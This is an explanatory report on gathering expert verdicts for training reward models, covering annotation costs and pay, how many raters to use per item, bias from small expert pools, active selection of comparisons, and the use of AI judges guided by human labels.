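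*Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports far lower costs for a large general dataset. Fewer than 20 trained annotators spent 10 seconds to 5 minutes on each pair, at an estimated cost of $0.10 to $0.70 per pair. Even the slowest pairs took about a twelfth as long as a TASTE pair. The annotators completed 2,000 to 3,000 pairs a week for about nine months.

The tasks were very different. Liu and colleagues gave priority to pairs with an objective answer and little controversy, such as whether a response states a fact correctly. Annotators could use search engines and AI models, and AI models had often already checked the responses. Annotators discarded pairs they could not decide. A search engine cannot settle which of two research proposals is more promising. For pairs that only a specialist could judge, Liu and colleagues considered AI models with tools the only practical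 alternative to paying for expensive experts. A developer that budgeted 70 cents a pair for clinicians' verdicts could underestimate the cost a hundredfold.

### More items or more verdicts per item

The 170 experts in the illustration produce 6,800 usable verdicts a month, and the developer has to decide how many to collect for each pair. The table is based on the assumptions that one response in each pair is truly better, that each expert identifies it 75% of the time, and that experts make their mistakes independently.

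| Verdicts per comparison | Comparisons a month | Comparisons per combination | Majority verdict correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6,800 | 19 | 75% |
| 3 | 2,267 | 6 | 84% |
| 5 | 1,360 | 4 | 90% |

One verdict per pair gives the widest coverage and the largest number of correct labels, but a quarter of the labels are wrong.

*Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) compared studies with the same budget and found that rating each document once consistently gave more stable results than rating half as many documents twice. This makes sense when the aim is an average over many cases, because a second rating of the same document reduces only the error from the rater, while rating a new document also reduces the error from an unrepresentative set of documents.

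Rating many items with only a few raters each can give unreliable results. *Building better AI benchmarks* (Korn and Welty, 2026) describes simulations by Google Research that used human ratings to compare two AI models. The models differed by design, and the researchers checked how reliably a test detected the difference as they varied the number of items from 100 to 50,000 and the number of raters per item from 1 to 500. The usual one to five raters per item were often too few, and reliable results often required more than ten. About 1,000 ratings in total could be enough if they were split well between items and raters, but a bad split could lead to unreliable conclusions even with more ratings.

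The best split between items and raters depended on what Korn and Welty measured. Adding items helped more than adding raters when they measured how often a model matched the majority verdict, but they needed more raters per item to measure how well it captured the full range of opinion. With only a few raters, a developer will often miss disagreement. If a third of all experts would prefer response B and the rest A, three experts chosen at random will all prefer A 30% of the time, but ten will do so less than 2% of the time.

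The total of 1,000 ratings is not a reliable rule. In similar simulations, *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) found that the number of ratings needed depended on how the researchers resampled their data. For accuracy, one resampling method required 500 ratings and another 2,500.

The raters whose labels were used in the Google simulations were also mostly not experts. In the largest dataset, 17,280 people had labelled social media comments for toxicity. Other datasets covered offensive language, the safety of chatbot conversations and tweets about jobs. Fewer verdicts per item might be enough on questions where experts' training makes them agree, but the psychiatrists and safety researchers in the previous section often disagreed.

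These simulations concern testing. In training, a reward model learns from many similar pairs at once, so occasional mistakes in single verdicts partly cancel out. If the 170 experts gave ten verdicts on every pair, they would produce only 680 comparisons a month, fewer than two per combination. A reasonable compromise is to collect one verdict on most training pairs and many on a small set reserved for testing and for measuring disagreement. Fifty such pairs with 12 verdicts each would take 600 of the month's 6,800 verdicts. At least two people still need to judge some of the training pairs, because without that overlap a developer will struggle to detect careless or dishonest reviewers.

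### Pay and supply in 2026

High pay is one way to enlarge the pool. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that in October 2026 recruiters were offering civil rights attorneys $400 an hour, condensed matter physics specialists $170 and software engineers up to $120. A year earlier, Bloomberg's *The New White-Collar Gig Economy* (2025) reported rates of hundreds of dollars an hour for some bankers, lawyers, engineers and doctors.

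Many listings offer far less. AITraining.jobs calculates the median advertised rate for each platform and field, and the differences in early December 2026 were very large:

| Field | Highest platform median | Lowest platform median |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine and nursing | $180 (Handshake AI) | $37 (Invisible) |
| Finance and accounting | $180 (Surge AI) | $18 (Volga Partners) |
| Law | $141 (IXO) | $20 (RWS TrainAI Community) |
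| Software and IT | $110 (IXO) | $30 (Rise Data Labs) |

Some of the difference is because platforms hire in different countries. But even among roles open to US residents, medians for law, medicine and finance combined ranged from $24 to $300. The lowest-paying listings probably attract people with different qualifications from the highest-paying ones, even when both ask for a "medical expert". These figures are advertised wages, so they exclude the margin a developer pays when it hires through a vendor.

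Mercor's payroll gives some idea of how much its contractors work. The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) reports that the company pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, or about $930 each per week. At $100 an hour, that would be about nine hours of work a week, though the average could also come from longer hours at lower rates. The contractors cover many professions, and comparisons are only part of their work. *AI companies are paying white-collar experts to train LLMs* (Malone, 2026) reports that platforms also hire professionals to review AI-generated work and demonstrate how they approach problems.

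The number of registered experts a vendor advertises, which may be in the millions, is a poor guide to how many can answer a particular question this month. The invented figures below show how quickly that total can shrink.

| Group | People |
|---|---|
| Registered with the vendor | 2,000,000 |
| Did paid work in the past month | 40,000 |
| Of those, doctors | 2,000 |
| Of those, psychiatrists | 100 |
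| Of those, regularly treat psychosis and can work in Spanish | 10 |
| Of those, available now and willing to read distressing conversations | 5 |

If these five people each worked 5 hours a month at the earlier pace, they would produce about 67 comparisons. Each comparison needs three verdicts, so each person would have to judge 60% of the pairs.

Broad job titles make the count even less certain. PYMNTS reports that experts are 30% of participants on the platform Prolific. To join as a lawyer there, an applicant needs verifiable professional experience and must pass a 10-to-15-minute test, but Prolific also accepts paralegals with significant legal experience. This check is sensible for general legal tasks, but it can't show whether someone is qualified to compare two answers about, say, the tax treatment of a cross-border merger.

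### What money does not quickly buy

Higher pay can attract psychiatrists from other work, but it can't increase their number in time for a project, because training one in the United States takes four years of medical school and usually four of residency. When several developers want the same specialists, higher pay may only move them between projects.

Some comparisons require secret knowledge. For example, judging whether an answer would help someone build a nuclear weapon may require a security clearance, which can take months to obtain. Even with clearance, an expert may be forbidden to tell a company which of two answers is more accurate, because the verdict could reveal classified information.

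Confidentiality also limits who can take part. Doctors and lawyers can't freely turn their own cases into prompts, and a developer should not send real conversations about self-harm to whoever is available. The developer may have to restrict such work to a few vetted people on secure systems, even if thousands of others are qualified.

Experts may also apply the wrong standard if vendors don't tell them whether they are judging a therapy app or a general assistant. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese report whose title means "Their new job is teaching AI to replace them", follows a copywriter it calls Katya. She took a job with Mercor that required a background check and monitoring software, but managers never told her which company's AI she was training or what the project was for.

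Katya's project involved writing example questions, ideal answers and detailed criteria, and each task took several hours. Work stopped two days after she started, and a supervisor cancelled the project a few days later. Mercor then offered her another job, with an induction on a Sunday evening, 45 minutes after she signed the contract. A surgeon or a barrister with cases the next morning probably couldn't accept such short notice, though an unemployed copywriter could. Sudden cancellations also waste the time reviewers spent learning a project's guidelines.

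Hard comparisons need long periods of concentration. Prolific tells lawyers that they must be ready for tasks that take an hour of uninterrupted work. Many practising professionals may have five free hours a month but only in ten-minute gaps, which would rule out such tasks.

Distressing material also limits how many hours experts can work. Someone who spends a day reading conversations about suicide may become upset or numb, and either could affect their verdicts. A limit of a few hours a week would protect the reviewers and the data, and offering more money to exceed it would be a mistake.

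Some qualified people don't want to do the work. In *Should an AI Hater Take Cash from an AI Firm?* (Horgan, 2026), a science writer describes an invitation to join one of Mercor's expert networks as a moral dilemma. If people with strong objections to AI tend to refuse, a qualified pool can still lack their point of view.

### How a small pool imprints its own views

A reward model trained on a few experts learns their personal standards along with their professional knowledge, and collecting more verdicts from the same experts doesn't solve this. Suppose the rate at which psychiatrists prefer a reply that urges the user to seek professional help has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points across the profession. Even with unlimited verdicts from each, an estimate from three randomly chosen psychiatrists would typically miss the profession's average by about 6 points (10/√3). With 30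 psychiatrists, the typical error would be about 2 points (10/√30).

TASTE shows how concentrated the influence can become. All ten researchers judged proposals, but only six supplied any of the final labels:

| | Candidate pairs before the limit | Final pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 166 | 92 |
| Labels from the largest contributor | 110 | 38 |
| Labels from the second-largest | 27 | 27 |
| Labels from the third-largest | 14 | 14 |
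| Labels from the other seven researchers | 15 | 13 |
| Effective number of reviewers | 2.1 | 3.5 |

The effective number of reviewers is the square of the total number of labels, divided by the sum of the squares of each person's label count. It equals ten if ten people contribute equally and one if a single person supplies every label. For the final TASTE labels it is about three or four, as if that many people had shared the work equally.

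The filters for strong confidence and a two-point score gap caused this concentration, because researchers who rarely met both conditions contributed few or no labels. Confidence may reflect temperament as well as knowledge. The limit on how often each proposal could appear happened to reduce the largest contributor's share from 66% to 41%. A developer worried about depending on one reviewer could directly limit how many labels each reviewer contributes.

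Recruitment can narrow a pool further. The ten researchers were based in the UK and the US and came from one fellowship programme and one research centre, and Baig and colleagues caution that other AI safety researchers may hold different views. Colleagues who learned from the same people may agree for that reason, so high agreement within a pool doesn't show that outsiders would agree. The pool also depends on who accepts paid expert work. Bianet describes a workforce that includes professionals facing layoffs, underemployed writers, recent graduates with advanced degrees, and people who do these jobs outside full-time work. Few of them are probably senior specialists with full schedules.

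A small pool of experts has more influence when developers use its judgments to guide AI models that label more data. Liu and colleagues trained their reward models on 26 million pairs, whose selection was guided by the work of fewer than 20 annotators. The annotators' personal views matter less in this case because about three quarters of the pairs were objective. The same approach would be riskier for questions on which experts firmly disagree. For example, the psychiatrists studied by Jafari and colleagues held firm and incompatible views on whether a chatbot should tell a distressed user that it is not a professional.

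Assigning cases at random among qualified experts prevents one person from setting the standard for an entire topic. Developers can also leave one expert's verdicts out of training and check how well the reward model predicts them. If its predictions are much worse for that expert than for the others, the expert may be careless or may hold a view that the rest of the pool lacks, and talking to them should help show which. This check is impossible when only one expert covers a language or topic. The developer should then record that the model's behaviour there depends on one person's judgement, and get a second opinion on at least a few cases.

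## Choosing which comparisons go to an expert

An expert pool that produces about 2,000 comparisons a month can judge only a tiny fraction of the pairs a developer could send it. The simplest approach is to choose pairs at random. In active selection, an algorithm instead estimates how much each verdict would improve the reward model and sends the experts the pairs that seem most useful.

### How much one verdict can reveal

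The estimate starts from the Bradley-Terry probability p that a reviewer prefers response A. In the earlier example, where p was 73%, a verdict for A corrected the scores by an amount proportional to 0.27, and a verdict for B by an amount proportional to 0.73. Squaring each correction, weighting it by its probability and adding the results gives 0.73 × 0.27² + 0.27 × 0.73², or about 0.20. For any p, this sum simplifies to p(1 − p). It is called the Fisher information about the score gap, and collecting more of it makes the estimated gap more precise.

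| Chance that a reviewer prefers A | p(1 − p) | Verdicts needed to match 100 verdicts at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 100 |
| 73% | 0.197 | 127 |
| 88% | 0.106 | 237 |
| 95% | 0.048 | 526 |
| 99% | 0.0099 | 2,525 |

A verdict on a pair where half of reviewers would choose A carries about five times as much information as one on a pair where 95% would. When 95% would choose A, the next verdict will probably be another A, so it adds little.

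But two replies that differ by a single comma are also close to 50%, and comparing them is a waste of time. The full expression, as given in the statistical survey by Liu, Shi and Sun, takes account of this:

information = p(1 − p) × Δφ × Δφᵀ.

Δφ is the difference between the two responses' embeddings, the lists of numbers a language model uses to represent text. Multiplying Δφ by its transpose, Δφᵀ, gives a grid of numbers that shows which features the verdict gives information about. For the two replies that differ by a comma, every number in the grid is close to zero. *Reviving The Classics* (2025) recommends choosing pairs with varied embedding differences, so that the data cover many features, and avoiding trivial pairs, where p is near 0 or 1.

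The expression is exact only if the developer trains just the final layer, which produces the score. Developers usually train the whole network, which makes the expression an approximation.

### Why a pair may be close to 50%

The developer doesn't know the true p, so they have to use the reward model's prediction. A prediction of 50% can have several causes, and an expert's verdict is much more useful in some of these cases than in others.

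| Cause | Value of another expert verdict |
|---|---|
| The reward model has seen few similar cases | High |
| The two responses are equally good | Low, since either choice is acceptable |
| Experts apply different standards | Low until the developer decides which standard to use |
| Reviewers overlook the important difference | Low until reviewers have more time or information |

The main objection to seeking out pairs near 50% is that an algorithm that chose pairs by p alone would keep sending experts the kinds of pairs that divided Jafari and colleagues' psychiatrists, and the experts would keep disagreeing.

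A developer can identify the cases in the first row by training an ensemble, a set of reward models that differ slightly. If five models give a pair probabilities of 49%, 50%, 50%, 50% and 51%, they all predict that reviewers will split. If they give 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%, the average is still 50%, but their predictions differ because the data have not settled the question, and an expert's verdict could.

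Choosing comparisons this way depends on how well the ensemble estimates its own uncertainty. *RewardUQ* (2026) compared common methods and found that the size of the underlying language model and its starting point mattered most. Most earlier studies started from general-purpose models and could have done better with one already tuned to score responses.

An ensemble can't help with differences that reviewers overlook, because all of its models learn from the same verdicts. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, distinguishes pairs that are hard because the responses are close in quality from pairs that are hard because the difference is hidden. In Xing's model, the logarithm of the odds of choosing A over B is

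η + β × Δ.

Here Δ is the difference in quality that a reviewer would recognise after careful thought, β is how much attention the reviewer gives it, and η covers habits unrelated to quality, such as favouring the first response. If β is close to zero and η is zero, reviewers split about 50/50 even when one response is far better. When attention is low, the number of verdicts needed to identify the better response grows with 1/β², so a quarter of the attention requires about 16 times as many verdicts. Xing concludes that choosing comparisons cleverly cannot make up for reviewers' lack of attention.

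Uneven attention can also mislead a reward model even when most reviewers are right about every pair. Xing gives an example in which answer A is best, B is second and C is worst, but A's advantages are hard to notice. Reviewers prefer A to B 60% of the time, A to C 60% of the time and B to C 88% of the time. A Bradley-Terry model trained on equal numbers of each comparison scores B above A, because B's clear win over C outweighs A's narrow wins. Xing also examined human votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing models, and found more inconsistency of this kind than chance would explain.

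One remedy is to give experts more time or background information on a sample of the pairs where their verdicts split near 50%. If 80% of the verdicts then favour one response, the experts had been missing a difference and the reviewing conditions need to change. If the verdicts still split, the developer can stop paying for more verdicts.

### Uncertainty sampling and optimal design

The simplest form of active selection is uncertainty sampling:

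1. Experts judge a small random batch of pairs, and the developer fits a reward model to their verdicts.
2. The reward model predicts p for every pair that nobody has judged.
3. The experts judge the pairs with predictions closest to 50%.
4. The developer refits the reward model with the new verdicts and returns to step 2.

The early batches depend on predictions from a poor model. A batch may also contain 50 versions of the same question, all with predictions near 50% for the same reason.

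Optimal experimental design avoids such duplicates by valuing each pair for what it adds to the rest of the data. In the most common version, D-optimal design, the algorithm sums the information from all the verdicts so far into a matrix. A larger determinant of this matrix means less overall uncertainty about the reward model's parameters. The algorithm adds the candidate pair that would increase the determinant most to the batch, updates the matrix and repeats until the batch is full.

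As an example with invented numbers, suppose a reward model depends on only two features, tone and safety. Existing verdicts provide 20 units of information about tone and 1 about safety, so the determinant is 20 × 1 = 20. Two candidate pairs are available:

| Candidate pair | p | Information added | New determinant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies differ in tone | 50% | 1 unit about tone | 21 × 1 = 21 |
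| Replies differ in safety | 80% | 0.64 units about safety | 20 × 1.64 = 32.8 |

Uncertainty sampling would choose the pair that differs in tone, while D-optimal design would choose the one that differs in safety, because the developer already knows a lot about tone. D-optimal design should therefore help with rare cases, which often involve features that the existing data barely cover, but only if the embeddings represent those features. If a reply that accepts a delusion and one that gently questions it have nearly the same embedding, the algorithm will treat them like the pair that differs by a comma.

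*Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (Zhao and Jun, 2026) points out that optimal design can waste verdicts on pairs whose winner is already clear. Suppose the estimated score gap is 3 ± 1.5 for one pair and 0.2 ± 0.6 for another. The first estimate is less precise, but all its plausible values are above zero, so the better response is known. The second gap could be positive or negative. Zhao and Jun subtract the size of the estimated gap from the margin of error, which gives −1.5 for the first pair and 0.4 for the second, and choose the pair with the highest result.

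They tested this rule on Anthropic's public set of human comparisons about helpfulness and harmlessness, revealing the stored verdicts in batches of 50 and averaging results over 50 runs. D-optimal design did well early but then improved slowly, and uncertainty sampling caught up after a slow start. The combined rule predicted human preferences better than either. When they used the reward models to pick the best of eight responses, its advantage over D-optimal design was smaller, and some of the differences could have been due to chance.

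Zhao and Jun also analyse a simplified problem that shows when their rule saves the most verdicts. A developer has d unrelated questions, all easy except one, which has a small score gap of ε. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, a method that spreads its verdicts evenly needs d/ε² of them, while theirs needs d + 1/ε². With 100 questions and a gap of 0.1, that is 10,000 verdicts against 200. Half of the 200 still go to the one near-tie, and a developer should ask whether knowing its winner is worth that much expert time.

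### Choosing the reviewer as well

The value of a verdict also depends on who gives it. Liu, Shi and Sun (2024), in *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, choose the conversation and the reviewer together. They give each reviewer a separate reliability for each subject, so a psychiatrist can have a high value for psychosis and a low one for tax law. If the reliability is β and the score gap is g, the reviewer chooses the better response with probability

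p = 1 / (1 + e^−βg).

The information in the verdict is then proportional to β² × p(1 − p). In this invented example, the psychiatrist has a reliability of 2 on psychosis and the general practitioner has a reliability of 1:

| Score gap | Information from the psychiatrist | Information from the general practitioner |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.79 | 0.24 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 0.05 |

One verdict from the psychiatrist on the close pair provides more information than three from the general practitioner. The psychiatrist would almost always choose the better response in the obvious pair, so a developer would learn little from that verdict about how much better it is. The formula therefore tends to reserve the most reliable reviewers for close pairs, which is also how a developer would want to use their time.

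In practice, the method works as follows:

1. The developer sorts prompts by subject and estimates each reviewer's reliability in each subject from past verdicts.
2. The algorithm calculates the information for every combination of pair and reviewer.
3. It selects the combinations that most increase the determinant of the total.
4. The reviewers judge their pairs, and the developer refits the reward model.

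Liu and colleagues report that choosing both the conversations and the reviewers gave better reward estimates than choosing only one or the other. They tested the method in simulations and on existing preference datasets, including PRISM, which records who gave each verdict.

A reviewer's reliability is hard to estimate on rare subjects, because they may have judged only a handful of such cases. The method also has the same weakness as giving less weight to reviewers who seem unreliable. A psychiatrist with an unusual but reasonable standard would get a low rating and so receive fewer cases.

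### Selecting pairs with a large gap

The largest recent comparison of selection methods gives evidence against choosing pairs near 50%. In *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026), 30 open models responded to each prompt. An ensemble estimated each response's score and the uncertainty in that score, a selection rule picked two of the 30 responses, and a language model judged which was better. The researchers retrained the ensemble after each batch, then used the finished datasets to train an 8-billion-parameter model and, separately, a reward model.

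This table gives the improvement over the starting model for some of the rules on about 60,000 prompts. The scores run from 0 to 1, and the team treats differences of at least 0.008 in the second column and 0.02 in the third as meaningful.

| Selection rule | Fine-tuned model, average of four tests | Reward model, one test |
|---|---|---|
| Two random responses | +0.046 | +0.278 |
| The pair with the most uncertain outcome | +0.016 | +0.297 |
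| Two responses that are both probably good | +0.023 | +0.224 |
| One probably good and one probably bad response | +0.127 | +0.312 |
| The pair with the largest plausible gap | +0.120 | +0.339 |
| A large model's response and a small model's, with no judging | +0.137 | +0.100 |

Choosing the most uncertain pair worked worse than random choice for fine-tuning and about as well for the reward model. The two rules that selected pairs with large gaps did well on both. With these rules, 5,000 to 10,000 comparisons produced a better fine-tuned model than 60,000 random ones, but reward models needed about 40,000 to match the full 60,000 chosen without active selection.

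A pair at 50% is the most informative only among pairs whose embeddings differ equally, so the success of large gaps does not contradict p(1 − p). Responses with a larger score gap usually have embeddings that differ more, and the information grows with the square of that difference. If pairs vary only in how far apart the two responses are on a single feature, the information is proportional to g² × p(1 − p), where g is the score gap. This is highest at a gap of about 2.4, where p is about 92%. Melikidze and colleagues add that a judge's verdict is less noisy when the gap is large than when the two answers are similar.

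The rule in the last row of the table needs no verdicts because it assumes that the large model's response is always better. Yet it produced the highest score for fine-tuning. Much of the improvement on those tests therefore came from contrasting good and bad responses, and is weak evidence of whether expert judgement was worth paying for.

A language model supplied all the verdicts in the experiment, and the prompts were general. The pipeline also collected one pair for every prompt, so it could not favour prompts about rare situations. Melikidze and colleagues list prompt selection and datasets for expert subjects as future work.

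### When random selection did as well

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found almost no benefit from active selection in online training, where the model writes new responses throughout, a judge compares them and the model learns from the verdicts immediately. The selection rule first took the prompts where the model was least sure what to write, then the response pairs with the largest estimated gap.

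They trained four models with up to 7 billion parameters on 10,000 examples each of harmlessness, helpfulness and general instructions. Again, no people supplied labels. The judges were three reward models of different strengths and three versions of OpenAI's GPT-5. With a strong open reward model as judge, the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 trained with either active or random selection beat its starting version in roughly 50% to 60% of comparisons, with no meaningful difference between the two methods. With GPT-5-mini as judge, active selection did worse than random selection on the same model.

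Active selection did help the weakest model, Gemma-2B, avoid collapse. In harmlessness training with one of the reward models, random selection lowered the model's accuracy on general tests by an average of 9.6 percentage points, and results varied greatly between runs. With active selection, its accuracy hardly changed. The stronger models were much less prone to collapse, so they had less to gain from active selection.

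Oh and colleagues also object that each round of active selection took about 20 times as long as a round of random selection. That matters when a model supplies cheap labels in seconds. If a comparison costs $75 in expert wages, as in the earlier illustration, the extra computing time is a minor expense. Their finding that the actively selected labels were no better than random ones is more serious.

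Both studies favoured large gaps, so that choice alone can't explain why their results differ, but the variety of responses might. Thirty responses from models of very different ability can form 435 pairs, many of them uninformative, so a good selection rule can improve a lot on random selection. Responses from a single model are more alike, and Oh and colleagues suggest that a random pair of them is already a good example to learn from. They tested only one selection rule, so a rule that sought variety might have done better.

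Neither study tested rare cases. Both had plenty of ordinary prompts about helpfulness and harmlessness, so a random sample already contains many examples of what the tests measure. The results are a good reason not to expect much from active selection on general data, but they don't show how it would perform when only one prompt in a thousand matters.

Experts add most when one reply is much worse than the other but the difference is hard for a lay reviewer to see, as when a warm and fluent reply subtly confirms a delusion. If a reply to a user in crisis is plainly dangerous, a lay reviewer can reject it without an expert's help. A developer could look for pairs that need an expert by having lay reviewers and experts judge the same sample, then training a model to predict where their verdicts will differ.

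### Google's search for misleading advertisements

Google worked on a problem in which useful cases were rare and people did the labelling. Krause and Chang (2025), in *Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels*, describe how its advertising-safety team trained models to recognise content that breaks its policies, such as clickbait. Less than 1% of the advertisements in production traffic are clickbait. The team used this loop:

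1. A language model reads a description of clickbait and labels a large number of advertisements as clickbait or harmless.
2. An algorithm groups similar advertisements within each label and looks for clickbait groups that overlap with harmless ones, since an overlap suggests that the model is confused.
3. Within each overlap, the algorithm finds very similar advertisements with different labels and sends them to experts. If there are too many, it gives priority to those that cover more of the range.
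4. The team uses some of the expert labels to test the model and the rest to fine-tune it.
5. The loop repeats until the model agrees with the experts as well as they agree with each other, or stops improving.

The team compared this with training on about 100,000 labels from crowdworkers, roughly 95% of which were "harmless". The expert sets had about 400 training examples for an easier task and 250 for a harder one, and about 40% of the examples were violations. The table shows agreement with experts, measured by Cohen's kappa.

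| | Easier task | Harder task |
|---|---|---|
| Other experts | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Crowdworkers | 0.59 | 0.41 |
| 1.8-billion-parameter model, crowd labels | 0.24 | 0.13 |
| 1.8-billion-parameter model, expert labels | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| 3.25-billion-parameter model, crowd labels | 0.36 | 0.23 |
| 3.25-billion-parameter model, expert labels | 0.56 | 0.38 |

The larger model improved by 55% to 65% with a tiny fraction of the labels, though it remained far below the experts. The smaller model did not improve, but it performed equally well with far fewer labels. Krause and Chang report that larger models in production have needed up to 10,000 times less data with no loss of quality.

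The experiment changed the labellers, the choice of examples and the share of violations at once, so it can't show how much of the gain came from active selection. A fairer test would also have had experts label 400 randomly chosen advertisements. However, a random sample of that size from production traffic would have contained fewer than four clickbait advertisements, so some form of selection was unavoidable.

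These were also classification labels rather than preference comparisons. An expert who decides whether an advertisement is clickbait applies one definition to one item, whereas someone comparing two replies must weigh several qualities. The closest equivalent for comparisons would be to find similar conversations in which the reward model favours opposite kinds of reply, such as responding to a hint with crisis resources in one and ignoring the same hint in the other. Nobody has shown that this works equally well. The original method applies more directly to the screening classifiers that find rare conversations.

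Krause and Chang also found that expert labels reliably beat crowd labels only when the experts' kappa was above about 0.8. Expert agreement comes close to that level on few of the hard behaviours described earlier. The threshold comes from Google's tasks and may be lower elsewhere. But in a set of only a few hundred labels, each mistaken or disputed label matters more. Before using such a small set, a developer should have several experts judge the same items and check that they agree.

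### Mixing cheap labels with expert ones

A developer can also buy cheap labels for most items and expert labels for a few. Mallen and Belrose (2024), in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, studied how to divide a fixed budget between the two. They used yes-or-no versions of standard language tests. A small model supplied the cheap labels, which contained mistakes, and the tests' known answers served as expert labels. They trained Llama 3 8B on the cheap labels first and then on the expert labels.

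An expert label cost $1 in an imaginary currency and a cheap label cost $0.10, so each budget below, in dollars, is the number of expert labels it could buy.

| Budget | Best way to spend it |
|---|---|
| Up to $64 | Only cheap labels |
| $256 to just under $1,024 | A mixture |
| $1,024 or more | Only good labels |

A developer with a very small budget can't afford enough good labels to teach the model the task. If the budget is large, good labels alone are enough, and adding cheap ones mostly adds errors. Between these extremes, the model can learn roughly what the task is from cheap labels, while good labels correct its mistakes. In one set of experiments, the best mixture at $257 was about 1,200 cheap labels and 135 good ones. Although 90% of the labels were cheap, more than half of the money went to the good ones.

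Mallen and Belrose also tried using uncertainty sampling to choose which examples got the good labels. With a budget of $257, accuracy rose from 77% to 79%, a gain within the margin of error. The method made no difference at the higher and lower budgets they tested.

Larger models needed fewer good labels. On a test of general knowledge, 256 to 1,024 good examples elicited most of Llama 3 70B's knowledge but did not reliably do the same for the 8B model. GPT-4o-mini reached 92% accuracy with ten examples, the fewest that OpenAI's fine-tuning service accepted, though OpenAI's earlier training may have made this test especially easy. In Google's results from the following year, larger models also benefited most from small expert sets. As models improve, the budget at which a developer should buy only expert labels seems to fall.

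That conclusion applies when the model already has the knowledge a task requires and only needs to learn to use it on request. Preferences about hard cases may be different, because a model can learn a lot of psychiatry without learning which of several reasonable standards the developer wants. *ActiveUltraFeedback* also found that reward models benefited from far more comparisons than fine-tuning did.

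Whether cheap labels are good value depends even more on the kind of mistakes they contain. Suppose one expert verdict costs as much as ten lay verdicts, the expert is right 75% of the time, and a coin toss settles tied votes. If lay reviewers are each right 61% of the time and make their mistakes independently, the majority of ten is also right about 75% of the time. But if most lay reviewers share a misconception and each is right only 45% of the time, the majority of ten is right 38% of the time, and adding more lay reviewers lowers that further. Cheap labels are therefore least suitable for comparisons where lay reviewers can't see the important difference.

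### When selection is worth the effort

How much active selection can help depends mainly on how much of the pool is already useful. In this illustration, experts can judge 1,000 pairs, and half of the pairs the algorithm selects are useful.

| Useful share of the pool | Useful pairs in a random 1,000 | Useful pairs in a selected 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500 | 500 |
| 10% | 100 | 500 |
| 1% | 10 | 500 |
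| 0.1% | 1 | 500 |

When half the pool is useful, a perfect algorithm could only double the yield of random selection. This may be why random selection was hard to beat on ordinary prompts, while Google could replace 100,000 labels with a few hundred. Selection is also harder when useful cases are rarer, so a real algorithm would probably be right less than half the time in the last row.

An algorithm that selects pairs by the reward model's uncertainty can miss rare failures that the model misjudges with high confidence. If the reward model gives a 99% probability that a reply confirming a delusion is the better one, p(1 − p) is only 0.0099, and the pair ranks at the bottom of the list. Google's loop could also miss a type of clickbait that the first model labelled harmless with high confidence and that resembled none of the examples near the boundary.

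A developer should first use a taxonomy and screening to find the rare situations, then set a minimum number of expert comparisons for each. Active selection can help choose pairs within a situation, favouring those on which an ensemble's members disagree or lay reviewers are likely to be wrong. Some comparisons in each situation should still be drawn at random, because only random draws can reveal mistakes that the reward model makes with high confidence.

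## Extending expert judgement with AI models and rubrics

Even when a developer chooses pairs well, each expert verdict covers only one pair. Developers try to get more from each hour of expert time by using expert verdicts to guide an AI judge, having experts write criteria for a model to apply, or giving experts AI help while they compare. These methods all leave part of the judgement to a model, so it matters how often the model would disagree with the experts.

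### Guiding an AI judge with human verdicts

An AI judge is a model that compares or scores responses in place of a person. In the Skywork-Reward-V2 project, Liu and colleagues used the work of fewer than 20 annotators to guide AI judges through millions of pairs. The team started with 40 million pairs from public datasets, many of which had labels written by language models, and ran this loop eight times:

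1. Annotators check some pairs, which form the "gold" set. Language models label a larger "silver" set.
2. The team trains a reward model on the silver set and tests it on the gold set.
3. For each gold pair, an algorithm looks for similar pairs that nobody has checked. It takes more of them if the reward model did badly on the gold pair.
4. Several language models label the new pairs. Their prompt includes the most similar gold pairs, with the human verdicts, as examples.

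The number of similar pairs in step 3 depends on p, the probability that the reward model assigned to the human verdict. If p is 50% or less, the algorithm takes eight pairs. Otherwise it takes 8 × (1 − p), rounded up, which is four pairs when p is 60% and one when p is 90%.

The loop produced about a million pairs, and the team automated the rest of the work. They kept a public pair if its label matched the reward model's preference, and had language models judge most of the others again. A second reward model, trained only on human-checked pairs, provided another test. About 26 million pairs remained after this filtering.

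Checking the pairs mattered far more than adding more of them. In an early version of the data, adding 12 million unchecked pairs did not improve on the team's initial reward model. But with 290,000 checked pairs, a model with 8 billion parameters beat the previous best open reward model, which had 70 billion. In a separate test of one round, filtering by language models alone raised the average score by 0.1 points, while filtering by people raised it by 2.3. Putting human-checked examples in the language models' prompts added 0.9 points to the score they reached alone.

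Many of the rejected labels seem to have been the wrong way round. When the team swapped the winner and loser in rejected pairs and trained on those as well, the average score rose from 85.8 to 88.6. Nobody checked the swapped pairs by hand, so some of the new labels are probably wrong too.

The project shows that a few people can correct AI judges on a huge scale when most pairs have an answer that someone can look up. A verdict on one factual error is a useful example for judging a similar one, but it is less clear that a verdict on one research proposal helps with the next.

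### How AI judges compare with experts

On TASTE, the test of research judgement, Baig and colleagues found that models matched the researchers' labels between 41% and 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers. Guessing would give 50%, and with only 92 pairs the margin of error is about ten percentage points. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored highest and was the only model to beat chance by more than that margin, though narrowly. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although Baig and colleagues note that both were among the best models at general agentic tasks. The team thinks future models could close the gap with researchers.

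Some of the models' mistakes had identifiable causes. Swapping the order of the two proposals changed a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to whether a proposal answered its prompt, even though their instructions, like the researchers', told them not to. For pairs written for the same prompt, 42% of the models' explanations relied on this consideration, compared with 5% for pairs written for different prompts. Removing the prompt raised accuracy on the 18 same-prompt pairs by 17 percentage points.

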